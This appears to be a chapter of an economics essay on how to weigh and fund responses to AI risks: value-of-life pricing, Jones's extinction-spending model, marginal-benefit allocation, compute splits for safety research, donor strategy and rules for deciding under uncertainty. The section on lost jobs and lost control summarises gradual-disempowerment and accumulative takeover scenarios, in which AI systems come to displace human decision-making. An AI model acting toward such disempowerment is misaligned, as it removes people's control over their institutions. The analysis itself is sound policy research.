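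The economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, and if the danger is 10 or 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year.

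The table puts very different harms in one column. The French hiring figures amount to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. If the 7.5% fall would have happened in exposed occupations anyway, about 55,000 of those lost contracts are unexplained. The table assumes, for illustration, that each lost contract costs a young person $25,000. For epidemics, it uses the biosecurity specialists' forecast that AI could raise the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%.

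| Harm | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permanent contracts, France | 55,000 × $25,000 | $1.4 billion a year |
| Added epidemic risk, worldwide | 1.2% × 100,000 deaths × $10 million | $12 billion a year |
| Reported cybercrime, United States, with or without AI | Reported losses | $21 billion a year |
| A 1% risk of extinction, American lives only | 1% × 340 million lives × $10 million | $34 trillion in all |

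The loss in the last row remains by far the largest even when spread over ten years. The risk of extinction over a decade would have to fall to about 0.006% for its expected yearly cost to match the cybercrime losses. Anyone who accepts both the monetary value placed on extinction and a probability anywhere near 1% will therefore rank extinction first, at least by expected loss.

On the scale in the Delphi study of 24 risks, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. This implies a price of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the American figure. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, and $100 billion would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths. The implied price rises to roughly $1 million per casualty two levels down the scale, where "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in costs.

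Part of the difference is justified, because people in poorer countries can pay less to avoid danger, so the average value of a life worldwide should be lower than the American one. If the value of a life were proportional to income and the average person in the world earned a sixth as much as an American, the worldwide average would be about $1.7 million, still 17 times the value the scale implies.

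Unemployment can reach the top of the scale through financial loss alone, and the loss required is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The experts put the chance of catastrophe with mitigation at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misalignment, but the 11% may mostly reflect expensive disruption and the 9% mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The figure for unemployment would presumably have been lower if the financial threshold had been $10 trillion, but nobody asked the experts about that threshold.

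### How much to spend against extinction

A price for lives says what safety is worth. It doesn't say how much to spend, because spending may not buy much safety. Jones's model combines the two. A typical person has an income *y* for a period of several years and divides it between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Otherwise the person goes on to a future worth *V*. They choose *x* to maximise

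u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β makes later satisfaction count for less. The person should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would do equally well as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

(share of income spent on safety) / (share consumed) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. As a cautious first guess, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be right.

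The full model gives a much higher answer. It needs a curve for how spending reduces risk, and Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly each dollar works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the danger arrives once, after ten years. A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

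| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
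| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The best budget for reducing risk can shrink as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP. The best budget rises to 15.8% if the same spending would remove 50%, but falls to 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because a smaller sum already removes most of the removable risk.

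Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. The best budget is zero when the product of three numbers is below one, because even the first dollar is then better spent on something else. The three numbers are the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the expected loss of life from the removable risk, valued in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it is 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

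A risk of 0.1% is close to some expert estimates. The median AI expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction. Whether someone favours spending nothing or spending more than most countries spend on defence can therefore depend on how fast they expect AI to advance.

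The weakest number in the model is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how spending a year's GDP would affect the risk of extinction, and much of the early money might achieve little because there are too few trained researchers. The model also combines malicious use and uncontrolled AI into a single risk, so it cannot help anyone divide a budget between them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

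*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly high figure by a different method. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which abundance is certain but people permanently give up part of their consumption each year. It finds that even for someone who puts the risk at only about 1%, the certain future would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption. But this figure is for removing the risk completely, which no available measure can do. Jones's figures are more useful for setting a budget because they allow for spending that fails to remove the risk.

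### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many people who want more spending to prevent catastrophes appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Their argument relies on longtermism, the view that these future people have great moral weight. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments do not need this argument and cannot use it. Many citizens do not believe that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept.

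They show instead that the danger to living people is large enough. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and, for full-scale nuclear war, 5%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.17, or 17%.

This is about 1.85% a decade if spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population of at most 9 billion, so an average person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1% a decade. That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

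At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. A programme that removed one-thousandth of that risk would be worth $34 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue that many measures pass this kind of cost-benefit test, and the options they describe include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. The test counts only people who are alive now, so it does not require extreme sacrifices.

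The argument does not depend entirely on AI. Without Ord's 10% for AI, the same calculation gives a risk of death of about 0.45% a decade, nearly half the original figure. The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the century is more doubtful. Shulman and Thornley accept that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be further off, though they think we will also be better prepared by then. Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't show that a measure should take priority over others that pass, as a good retraining scheme for displaced workers might.

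### What a sum in dollars leaves out

Two hypothetical risks show how much the comparison depends on how we count losses. A wave of unemployment has a 30% chance of costing workers $1 trillion five years from now, an expected loss of $300 billion. Human extinction has a 0.03% chance of happening fifty years from now. If we count only the lives of 340 million Americans and value each at $10 million, its expected loss is about $1 trillion.

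| How the losses count | Unemployment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | $300 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Discounted at 1% a year | $285 billion | $608 billion |
| Discounted at 3% a year | $259 billion | $228 billion |
| At 3%, with workers' losses weighted fourfold | $1,035 billion | $228 billion |
| At 3%, with one future generation | $259 billion | $684 billion |
| At 3%, if the lost wages never return | $1,725 billion | $228 billion |

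Discounting makes a later loss count for less. At 3% a year, a dollar in fifty years is worth 23 cents today, and at 1% it is worth 61 cents. Jones uses about 1% and Growiec and Prettner use 3%, and in the table this difference alone reverses the ranking. It makes sense to discount money, because it can earn a return in the meantime and because people will probably be richer later and need it less. It is much harder to argue that a death matters less because it comes later. Jones points out that life becomes more valuable to people as they grow richer. If the value of a life rose by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate would reduce the weight of future deaths by only about 1% a year, and extinction would again rank higher.

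Who bears the loss matters more for lost jobs than for extinction, which would kill everyone. If wages fall by $10 billion and profits rise by $10 billion, a plain sum shows no loss, although the workers are poorer. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on people with less. In Jones's model, an extra dollar brings four times as much satisfaction to someone who consumes half as much. The model has only one typical person, so this doesn't affect Jones's results, but the fourth row of the table applies it to workers who live on half the average, which puts unemployment well ahead.

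The people who bear the harm are also often not the ones who decide about it. In the Delphi study, experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers, governments and standards bodies. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the total harm.

Jones deliberately limits how much weight future generations get, adding only one more population the size of today's. Its members are newborns, with about twice as much life ahead of them as a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival, and extinction again ranks first in the table at a 3% discount rate. Counting every possible descendant would make the figure for extinction far larger than all the others, even if its probability were tiny.

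These figures already partly account for irreversibility. The value of a statistical life covers the years that living people would lose, and the extra generation covers some of the lives that would never begin. Neither covers the chance to notice and correct a mistake, which a government still has after a badly handled recession but nobody would have after extinction.

Economic harm can be irreversible too. Suppose the $1 trillion consists of $200 billion a year for five years, after which workers find other jobs. If they never do, the loss continues forever. At a 3% discount rate, its present value when it begins is $200 billion / 0.03 = $6.7 trillion. Unemployment then has by far the larger expected loss, even without extra weight for poorer people. Most economists who expect AI to create new jobs would reject the assumption that these workers never find other jobs, but the ranking depends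 on it.

### When lost jobs lead to lost control

Economic harm and loss of control may be stages of one process, though all of these comparisons treat them as separate entries. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden and final disaster, from accumulative ones. In accumulative risks, smaller harms of the sort usually discussed as ethical or social problems can build up until they pass a critical threshold. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, but Kasirzadeh replies that a combination can do the same damage.

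Her illustrative scenario, a "perfect storm", combines manipulation, cyber and biological threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes it, these slowly wear down political and economic institutions until society can no longer absorb a shock, and a chain of failures leads to irreversible collapse. On this account, a wave of unemployment that looked survivable by itself could matter because it left society less able to withstand a later attack.

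*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives economic displacement a more direct role in loss of control. In its account, AI systems replace human labour and then take over economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate what people read and watch. Officials leave more and more to AI systems, and the state still works efficiently but no longer needs its citizens' participation. At each step, a firm or ministry may only be choosing the cheaper or better option. The process does not require a hostile system or any single breakthrough in AI. People lose influence over the institutions that govern them, and eventually they cannot get it back.

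Jobs and control are linked because people's influence rests partly on being needed. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers employed and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the state's revenue, both sources of influence weaken, even if everyone can still vote.

This could change the sums considerably. Suppose the wave of unemployment in the table had a 1% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment, and that people considered this a tenth as bad as extinction. That risk would add 0.30 × 0.01 × $340 trillion, or about $1 trillion, to an expected loss of $300 billion before discounting. An analyst would have to avoid counting the same $1 trillion again under loss of control.

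Jedlička thinks the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues are unlikely to unfold as written, because the societies in them barely react. Both scenarios include feedback between the economy, culture and politics, but it always makes matters worse. He finds hardly any conflict in them and no negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows it down. People act on what they believe is coming, as bank customers do when they withdraw their savings after hearing a rumour of bankruptcy. They can organise, refuse to use a technology or vote for those who promise to restrict it. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's idea that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

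Some evidence supports Jedlička's objection. In a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, although economists had not established that it had reduced employment. A public that worries this early is unlikely to drift into mass unemployment without noticing. But people may notice the problem and still be unable to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that removes people's means of resistance, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, while employers and governments still need people.

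Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a "social singularity", a break in the social order, before the technology arrives. If he is right, some of the damage that the gradual scenarios place decades away could come sooner, in the form of conflict over AI.

The gradual scenarios have other weaknesses. Kasirzadeh's depends on a threshold that nobody knows how to locate, so almost any bad news about AI can look like a step towards it. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues ends in loss of control only if no humans still direct the AI systems. If a few owners or officials do, most people have lost their influence, but the outcome is power concentration. Current employment data cannot settle these questions. They show fewer openings for young people in some occupations, but no displacement across the economy as a whole.

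The possibility that job losses lead to gradual disempowerment affects the choice of remedy. If displacement is only a loss of income, unemployment benefits address much of the harm by replacing part of the lost wage. They would do far less against gradual disempowerment, because people who live on state payments cannot put pressure on the state by withholding their labour.

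## Dividing effort by marginal benefit

The risk with the largest expected loss need not get the next unit of effort. More effort may do little to reduce it, or other people may already have taken the easiest measures against it. In an example from outside AI, Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, estimated Iowa's expected yearly loss from 16 hazards, including tornadoes, cyberattacks and epidemics. They then looked for the best way to spend a given budget on the 52 projects in the state's emergency plan.

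Without any projects, the expected loss was about $7.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. Yet at every budget, the model's selection included a $24,000 project to protect sewage pumping stations from floods. Only four of the 52 projects address disease, all of them general measures such as awareness campaigns. Once the state has funded those four, the plan has no other projects for reducing the state's largest risk.

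The returns also fell steeply. The first $1 million cut the expected loss from $7.6 billion to $5.0 billion, and the second cut it only to $4.6 billion. Beyond $30 million, an extra dollar prevented less than a dollar of loss. The estimates of what each project achieves are the weakest numbers. Akbari and MacKenzie converted them from letter grades in the state's plan, using a method they admit is arbitrary. An A-grade project gets the same percentage reduction whether it costs $24,000 or $8 million, which makes cheap projects look better than they are. Most of the chosen projects stayed the same when Akbari and MacKenzie tried other conversions, but none of those took price into account either.

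### The rule

Suppose that effort *x* lowers a risk's probability from *p* to *p*e^(−*kx*), where *k* measures how well the effort works. If *k* is 0.03, each unit removes about 3% of whatever probability remains, so 23 units halve the risk and another 23 halve it again. For a harm of size *L*, the remaining expected loss is *pL*e^(−*kx*), and the marginal benefit, per unit of further effort, is

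k × p × L × e^(−kx).

Now suppose that the next unit would prevent more loss if it went to misuse than if it went to economic harm. Moving a little effort from economic harm to misuse would then lower the total. No such move can help once the marginal benefit is equal for all the risks that receive effort. A risk should receive nothing only if even its first unit would prevent less than this common value, λ. Because every marginal benefit falls as effort rises, no other split can do better. The best effort for each funded risk is

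x = (1/k) × ln(kpL/λ),

with λ chosen so that the efforts add up to the budget.

In an invented example, a funder has 100 units of effort, and *k* is 0.03 for all three risks. Economic harm has a probability of 0.5 and a size of 10, misuse 0.2 and 50, and loss of control 0.05 and 400. Without any effort, the expected losses are 5, 10 and 20, respectively.

The first 23 units of effort should all go to loss of control, which halves its expected loss to 10, the same as misuse. The next 46 should be split equally between loss of control and misuse, which brings each down to 5, the same as economic harm. The last 31 should be split equally among all three.

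| Division of the 100 units | Economic harm | Misuse | Loss of control | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 10 | 33 | 56 | 11.0 |
| Even split | 33 | 33 | 33 | 12.9 |
| Everything on the largest risk | 0 | 0 | 100 | 16.0 |
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 |

This funder cares only about expected loss and has no doubts about the probabilities. Such doubts would be a separate reason to spread effort, but here the funder supports work on all three risks only because of diminishing returns. With a budget of only 20 units, it should spend everything on loss of control.

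If the probability of loss of control is 0.01 instead of 0.05, its expected loss falls to 4, the smallest of the three, and the best split becomes about 28, 51 and 21. Effort depends on the logarithm of the probability, so a fivefold disagreement about that probability moves just over a third of the budget and still leaves some of it for loss of control.

If loss of control again has a probability of 0.05, but work on it is only a third as effective as work on the other risks (*k* = 0.01), the first 13 units should go to misuse, even though its expected loss is half that of loss of control. But the best split of all 100 units is about 10 for economic risks, 33 for misuse and 58 for loss of control, almost the same as before, because the returns to less effective work also diminish more slowly. With *k* at 0.005, the split is about 20, 43 and 37. Low effectiveness therefore matters most to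 someone with a small budget.

Part of a risk may also be impossible to remove with any amount of spending, as in Jones's model of extinction risk. The rule should count only the removable part. If half the probability of loss of control cannot be removed and *k* is 0.03 for all three risks, the best split is about 18 for loss of control and 41 for each of the other two.

Versions of this problem are older than AI. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, gave a simple mathematical way to divide limited effort between two related tasks. By 1961, search planners, who decide where to look for a lost object, had solved their version for an exponential curve relating search effort to the chance of finding the object. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought this curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses.

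The curve may not suit AI risk because it makes the first unit of funding the most productive, whereas a new research field may need trained people and equipment before it produces anything. If a programme achieves nothing until it has received 60 units, a funder who splits 100 units evenly among three such programmes gets nothing for the money. That funder should compare what each programme would achieve if completed and pay for one in full.

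### A laboratory's computing power

The example doesn't specify where the 100 units come from or when to spend them. A laboratory must decide both, because any computing power it gives to safety research has to come from its other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, which makes its AI more powerful, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top human experts.

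Moving computing power to safety research directly increases that research by the same amount whether the power comes from serving customers or from capability research, but the side effects differ. Taking it from customers reduces their service, while stronger models still arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but also prolongs people's exposure to each dangerous generation. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free once it has finished.

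Gan compares customers and capability research as sources of computing power for safety by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Customers are the better source if they will get more than about 63.5% of the computing power after development ends. Below that, capability research should contribute too. Each further cut harms customers more than the last, so a larger safety effort should draw more on capability research. According to one laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. By Gan's calculation, capability research would be the better source there even if customers could use all the computing power it later frees.

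Safety work protects against more of the danger when it is done early. In the model, taking computing power from customers for safety work and using more of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Gan took the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer these figures as estimates of the real danger. A regulator enforcing such a split would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and some work is both.

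### Why a small donor should back one cause

A person with a few hundred dollars to give faces a different problem from a laboratory or a ministry. In *Giving your all*, published in *Slate*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argues that such a person should give everything to a single cause. He considers someone who plans to give first to CARE, which fights poverty, and then to the American Cancer Society. Learning that a stranger has also given to CARE should not change the donor's decision to give there first. The donor's own first gift makes no more difference to CARE's finances than the stranger's, so it is no reason to switch causes for the second gift. Landsburg suspects that people who spread their gifts often want to feel good about giving.

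*The one charity theorem* gives the mathematical argument for this. A small gift hardly changes a cause's marginal benefit, so the good it does is close to the gift multiplied by that marginal benefit. A small donor therefore does the most good by giving everything to the cause with the highest marginal benefit. Suppose that everyone else has split the 100 units in the invented example evenly. One more unit then prevents 0.22 of expected loss if it all goes to loss of control, but only 0.16 if half goes to misuse. Splitting would make sense only if the donor had more than 23 units, almost a quarter of what everyone else has spent. If the others had already found the best split, all three causes would have the same marginal benefit and the donor could pick any cause.

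The argument is weaker for large actors. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical individual donors. A large foundation can use up a cause's best opportunities by itself. According to Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the gift must be big enough to lower the best cause's marginal value to that of the next one. Causes can also depend on each other. Buchak borrows Snowden's example of one charity that diagnoses a disease and another that cures it, where money for either makes money for the other more valuable. A team that detects dangerous behaviour in AI models and a team that corrects it could be related in the same way.

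Coordination is a problem even for small donors. Suppose 100 donors with one unit each see the same figures and choose at the same time. All of them would give to loss of control, and the remaining expected loss would be 16.0 instead of 11.0. If they gave in turn and could see earlier gifts, they would reach the best split without planning it. A friend's letter in *Diversity In Giving* (2011) suggests that donors whose choices are correlated might diversify or leave part of the choice to chance. In the example, each donor could give the whole unit to loss of control with 56% probability, to misuse with 33% and to economic harm with 10%.

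Donors also learn from giving. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* mentions that someone who gives to several charities may find it easier to get information about each, and that new evidence may change a donor's mind about which is best. This supports making small exploratory grants, then a larger commitment to whatever turns out well, rather than giving equal shares every year. A donor who gives $200 a year is unlikely to learn much this way.

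Buchak gives another reason for splitting that does not depend on diminishing returns. Suppose each of two charities does either 1 or 2 units of good per $100, with equal chances and independently of the other. Giving $200 to one charity yields 2 or 4 units, with equal chances. Giving $100 to each has a 50% chance of yielding 3 units, a 25% chance of yielding 2 and a 25% chance of yielding 4. The average is 3 in both cases, but splitting makes the extremes less likely, and Buchak thinks a donor can reasonably prefer that. Snowden disagrees, because he thinks people should maximise expected welfare when the welfare at stake is other people's.

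Even on Buchak's view, a cautious donor sometimes has reason to give to only one charity. If everyone else is giving to charity A, giving the whole $200 to charity B is the better hedge, because it spreads donors' combined giving across both charities. The same reasoning could lead a small funder who worries equally about misuse and loss of control to fund work only on the risk that others have neglected.

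### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few funders can write down a curve for each risk. Many, particularly in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, instead compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. With careful definitions, the three multiply to give the marginal benefit:

- importance is the loss that solving the whole remaining problem would prevent
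- tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more effort would solve
- neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit would increase the existing effort.

On the exponential curve, using fractions instead of percentages, these are *pL*e^(−*kx*), *kx* and 1/*x*. Their product is *k* × *pL*e^(−*kx*), which is the marginal benefit. The table applies this to the three invented risks, assuming others have already spent 60 units on economic harm, 30 on misuse and 10 on loss of control.

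| Risk | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 0.83 | 1.8 | 1/60 | 0.02 |
| Misuse | 4.1 | 0.9 | 1/30 | 0.12 |
| Loss of control | 14.8 | 0.3 | 1/10 | 0.44 |

The next unit of effort would prevent about 18 times as much loss if it went to loss of control rather than economic harm. Loss of control still has the lowest tractability, even though a unit of effort removes the same 3% of any of these risks. This is because tractability is measured per 1% increase in effort, and 1% of the small effort that loss of control now receives is very little. A low score on one factor is therefore not enough reason to drop a cause.

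People who use the method informally often take tractability to mean how much the next unit of effort would achieve. If they then multiply by neglectedness, they count neglect twice and overrate obscure causes. Neglect is also a poor guide when a field is empty because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. It is a better argument when someone can name useful work that nobody has funded, as some researchers do for coups carried out with AI.

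Leaving out tractability can be just as misleading. *A critique of The Precipice* faults Toby Ord's book on existential risk for not dealing with it properly. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 6 from AI and 1 in 100,000 from asteroids, eliminating the AI risk would be worth about 17,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk. But no budget can eliminate the AI risk, and the ratio of the probabilities doesn't show how much of either risk a million dollars would remove.

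### Several risks that could each end everything

The rule treats each risk's expected loss as separate from the others. That is reasonable for job losses and ordinary cyberattacks, but not for extinction risks, because humanity has to survive all of them to have a future. If the chances of surviving two independent risks are *s₁* and *s₂*, the chance of surviving both is *s₁* × *s₂*, so raising *s₁* by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by only *s₂* percentage points.

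Preventing one catastrophe is worth more when the others are unlikely. Suppose loss of control has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance. Cutting the loss-of-control risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, while cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises it by 0.80. The first reduction is worth about 24% more, which matches the figure the philosopher Adam Elga gives for a risk with an 80% chance of survival. He agrees that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. With Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, the difference is about 8%, far smaller than the disagreement over the estimates themselves.

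The effect is large for a pessimist. If each of two independent risks has a 90% chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving both. Eliminating one risk raises that to 10%, a gain of 9 percentage points, and eliminating the other as well adds 90 more. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will cause extinction therefore has little reason to try to prevent pandemics for the sake of the distant future, unless the AI risk can also be reduced. The years that people would live in the meantime could still be a reason to prevent them.

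Averting one catastrophe that people would survive also leaves less money for averting others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost. In an invented example, a country might rightly be willing to give up 40% of its income to avert any one of three disasters, each of which would cost 35% to avert. Averting each disaster is worthwhile when considered alone, but averting all three would cost 105% of the country's income.

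### Less likely scenarios that are easier to influence

An actor may do the most good by preparing for a scenario that it considers unlikely. Suppose that a laboratory puts the chance that one of its own models causes a catastrophe at 1%, and the chance that a rival's model does so at 4%. A year's work could halve the first risk but would reduce the second by only a twentieth. The laboratory would then prevent 0.5 percentage points of risk by working on its own models, but only 0.2 points by working on a rival's. A government that can regulate every laboratory might reasonably focus on the larger risk instead.

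The amount of danger also affects how much good the same work can do. In both of Gan's cases, the extra safety effort removes roughly half of the danger that builds up over the 18 months. Halving this accumulated danger turns a chance of survival *s* into √*s*. If survival starts at 25%, it rises to 50%, a gain of 25 points. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 10%, a gain of 9 points, and if it starts at 99%, the gain is half a point.

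Suppose someone gives 60% probability to a risk model in which humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and 40% to one in which it has a 25% chance. They can do work that halves the hazard rate under only one of these models, which would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 10% under the first or from 25% to 50% under the second. Work suited to the first model adds 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 percentage points to the expected chance of survival, and work suited to the second adds 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, so they should prepare for the second even though it is less likely.

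The calculation still has to account for how likely each model is. If this person gave the more hopeful model a probability below about 26%, work suited to the grimmer one would have the higher expected benefit. People who assume a model is true because their own skills would matter under it can easily forget to weigh its probability, and they may also overestimate how much they could change if it were true.

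## Hedging when the probabilities are in dispute

Two people who put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 5% and 50% can calculate marginal benefit in the same way and arrive at opposite budgets. They may still disagree when the money has to be spent. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some require a probability for every risk model, while others require only a list of possible scenarios and an estimate of what each policy would achieve in each one.

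### Two policies in two worlds

Suppose a government can choose between an open policy, which lets anyone build, study and share powerful AI, and a restrictive one, which reserves it for a few licensed laboratories. The benefits of each policy depend on how AI develops.

| Policy | AI stays normal | AI becomes uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 0 |
| Restrictive | 60 | 80 |

Suppose also that the government can divide a budget between the two policies, and that results are proportional to spending. If a share *s* goes to the open policy, the yield is 60 + 40*s* in the normal world and 80 − 80*s* in the uncontrollable one.

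The standard rule is to average the models and maximise expected value. Each model gets a weight, the probability that it is right, and the government chooses the policy with the highest

sum over models of (weight of the model) × (yield of the policy if the model is right).

If *p* is the probability of the uncontrollable world, the open policy has an expected yield of 100(1 − *p*), and the restrictive policy has 60(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 60 + 20*p*. These are equal when *p* is one third. If *p* is lower, the whole budget should go to the open policy, and if it is higher, to the restrictive one. Splitting the budget never gives a higher expected yield than the better policy alone, because the result is a weighted average of the two.

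Brock, Durlauf and West (2004), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, apply this idea to economic policy through Bayesian model averaging, in which analysts give each model an initial weight and revise it as data arrive. The main argument for averaging is that it uses all the planner's beliefs and keeps them consistent with one another. It also leads directly to a choice. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003) complain that analysts often judge a policy by whether its estimated effect is statistically significant, which doesn't link findings to outcomes as directly.

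A dispute about *p* affects the choice of policy only if the estimates fall on both sides of one third. Lohn discusses two groups of forecasters, who put the probability of existential catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%. If they used those figures for *p*, both groups would choose the open policy here. But if the open policy did 1,000 units of damage in the uncontrollable world instead of yielding nothing, the threshold would fall to 3.6% and the two groups would choose differently.

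Someone with no idea what *p* is might give every model the same weight. Which policy wins then depends on how they count the models, even if they learn nothing new about AI. With two worlds, *p* is one half and the restrictive policy wins. If they count the mirage, normal technology and autonomous power views separately, and treat only the last as the uncontrollable world, *p* is one third and the policies tie. If they then divide normal technology into a fast and a slow version, *p* falls to one quarter and the open policy wins.

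**Maximin** does without *p*. The planner finds the lowest yield of each option in any world and chooses the option whose lowest yield is highest:

maximise over *s* the smaller of 60 + 40*s* and 80 − 80*s*.

If the government had to choose only one policy, it would choose the restrictive one, which always yields at least 60. The best split, *s* = 1/6, guarantees the same yield of 66.7 in both worlds. A guarantee is worth most to someone who could not recover from a bad result. It also makes sense against an intelligent opponent, such as an attacker who looks for the weakest defence.

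**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each yield with the best that was possible in the same world. With a share *s* on the open policy, regret is 100 − (60 + 40*s*) = 40(1 − *s*) in the normal world and 80*s* in the uncontrollable one. The planner then chooses to

minimise over *s* the larger of 40(1 − *s*) and 80*s*.

The two are equal at *s* = 1/3, where regret is 26.7 in both worlds.

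| Share for the open policy | Yield if normal | Yield if uncontrollable | Lowest yield | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| One half | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One third | 73.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| One sixth | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| None | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Maximin and minimax regret give similar advice here, but they can differ widely. Suppose the open policy would yield 1,000 in the normal world instead of 100, perhaps because it speeds up medical research. Under maximin, the open policy's share then falls from 17% to 2%, even though the policy has become more valuable, because a very small share is now enough to raise the outcome in the normal world to the level of the outcome in the other world. Under minimax regret, the share rises to 92%.

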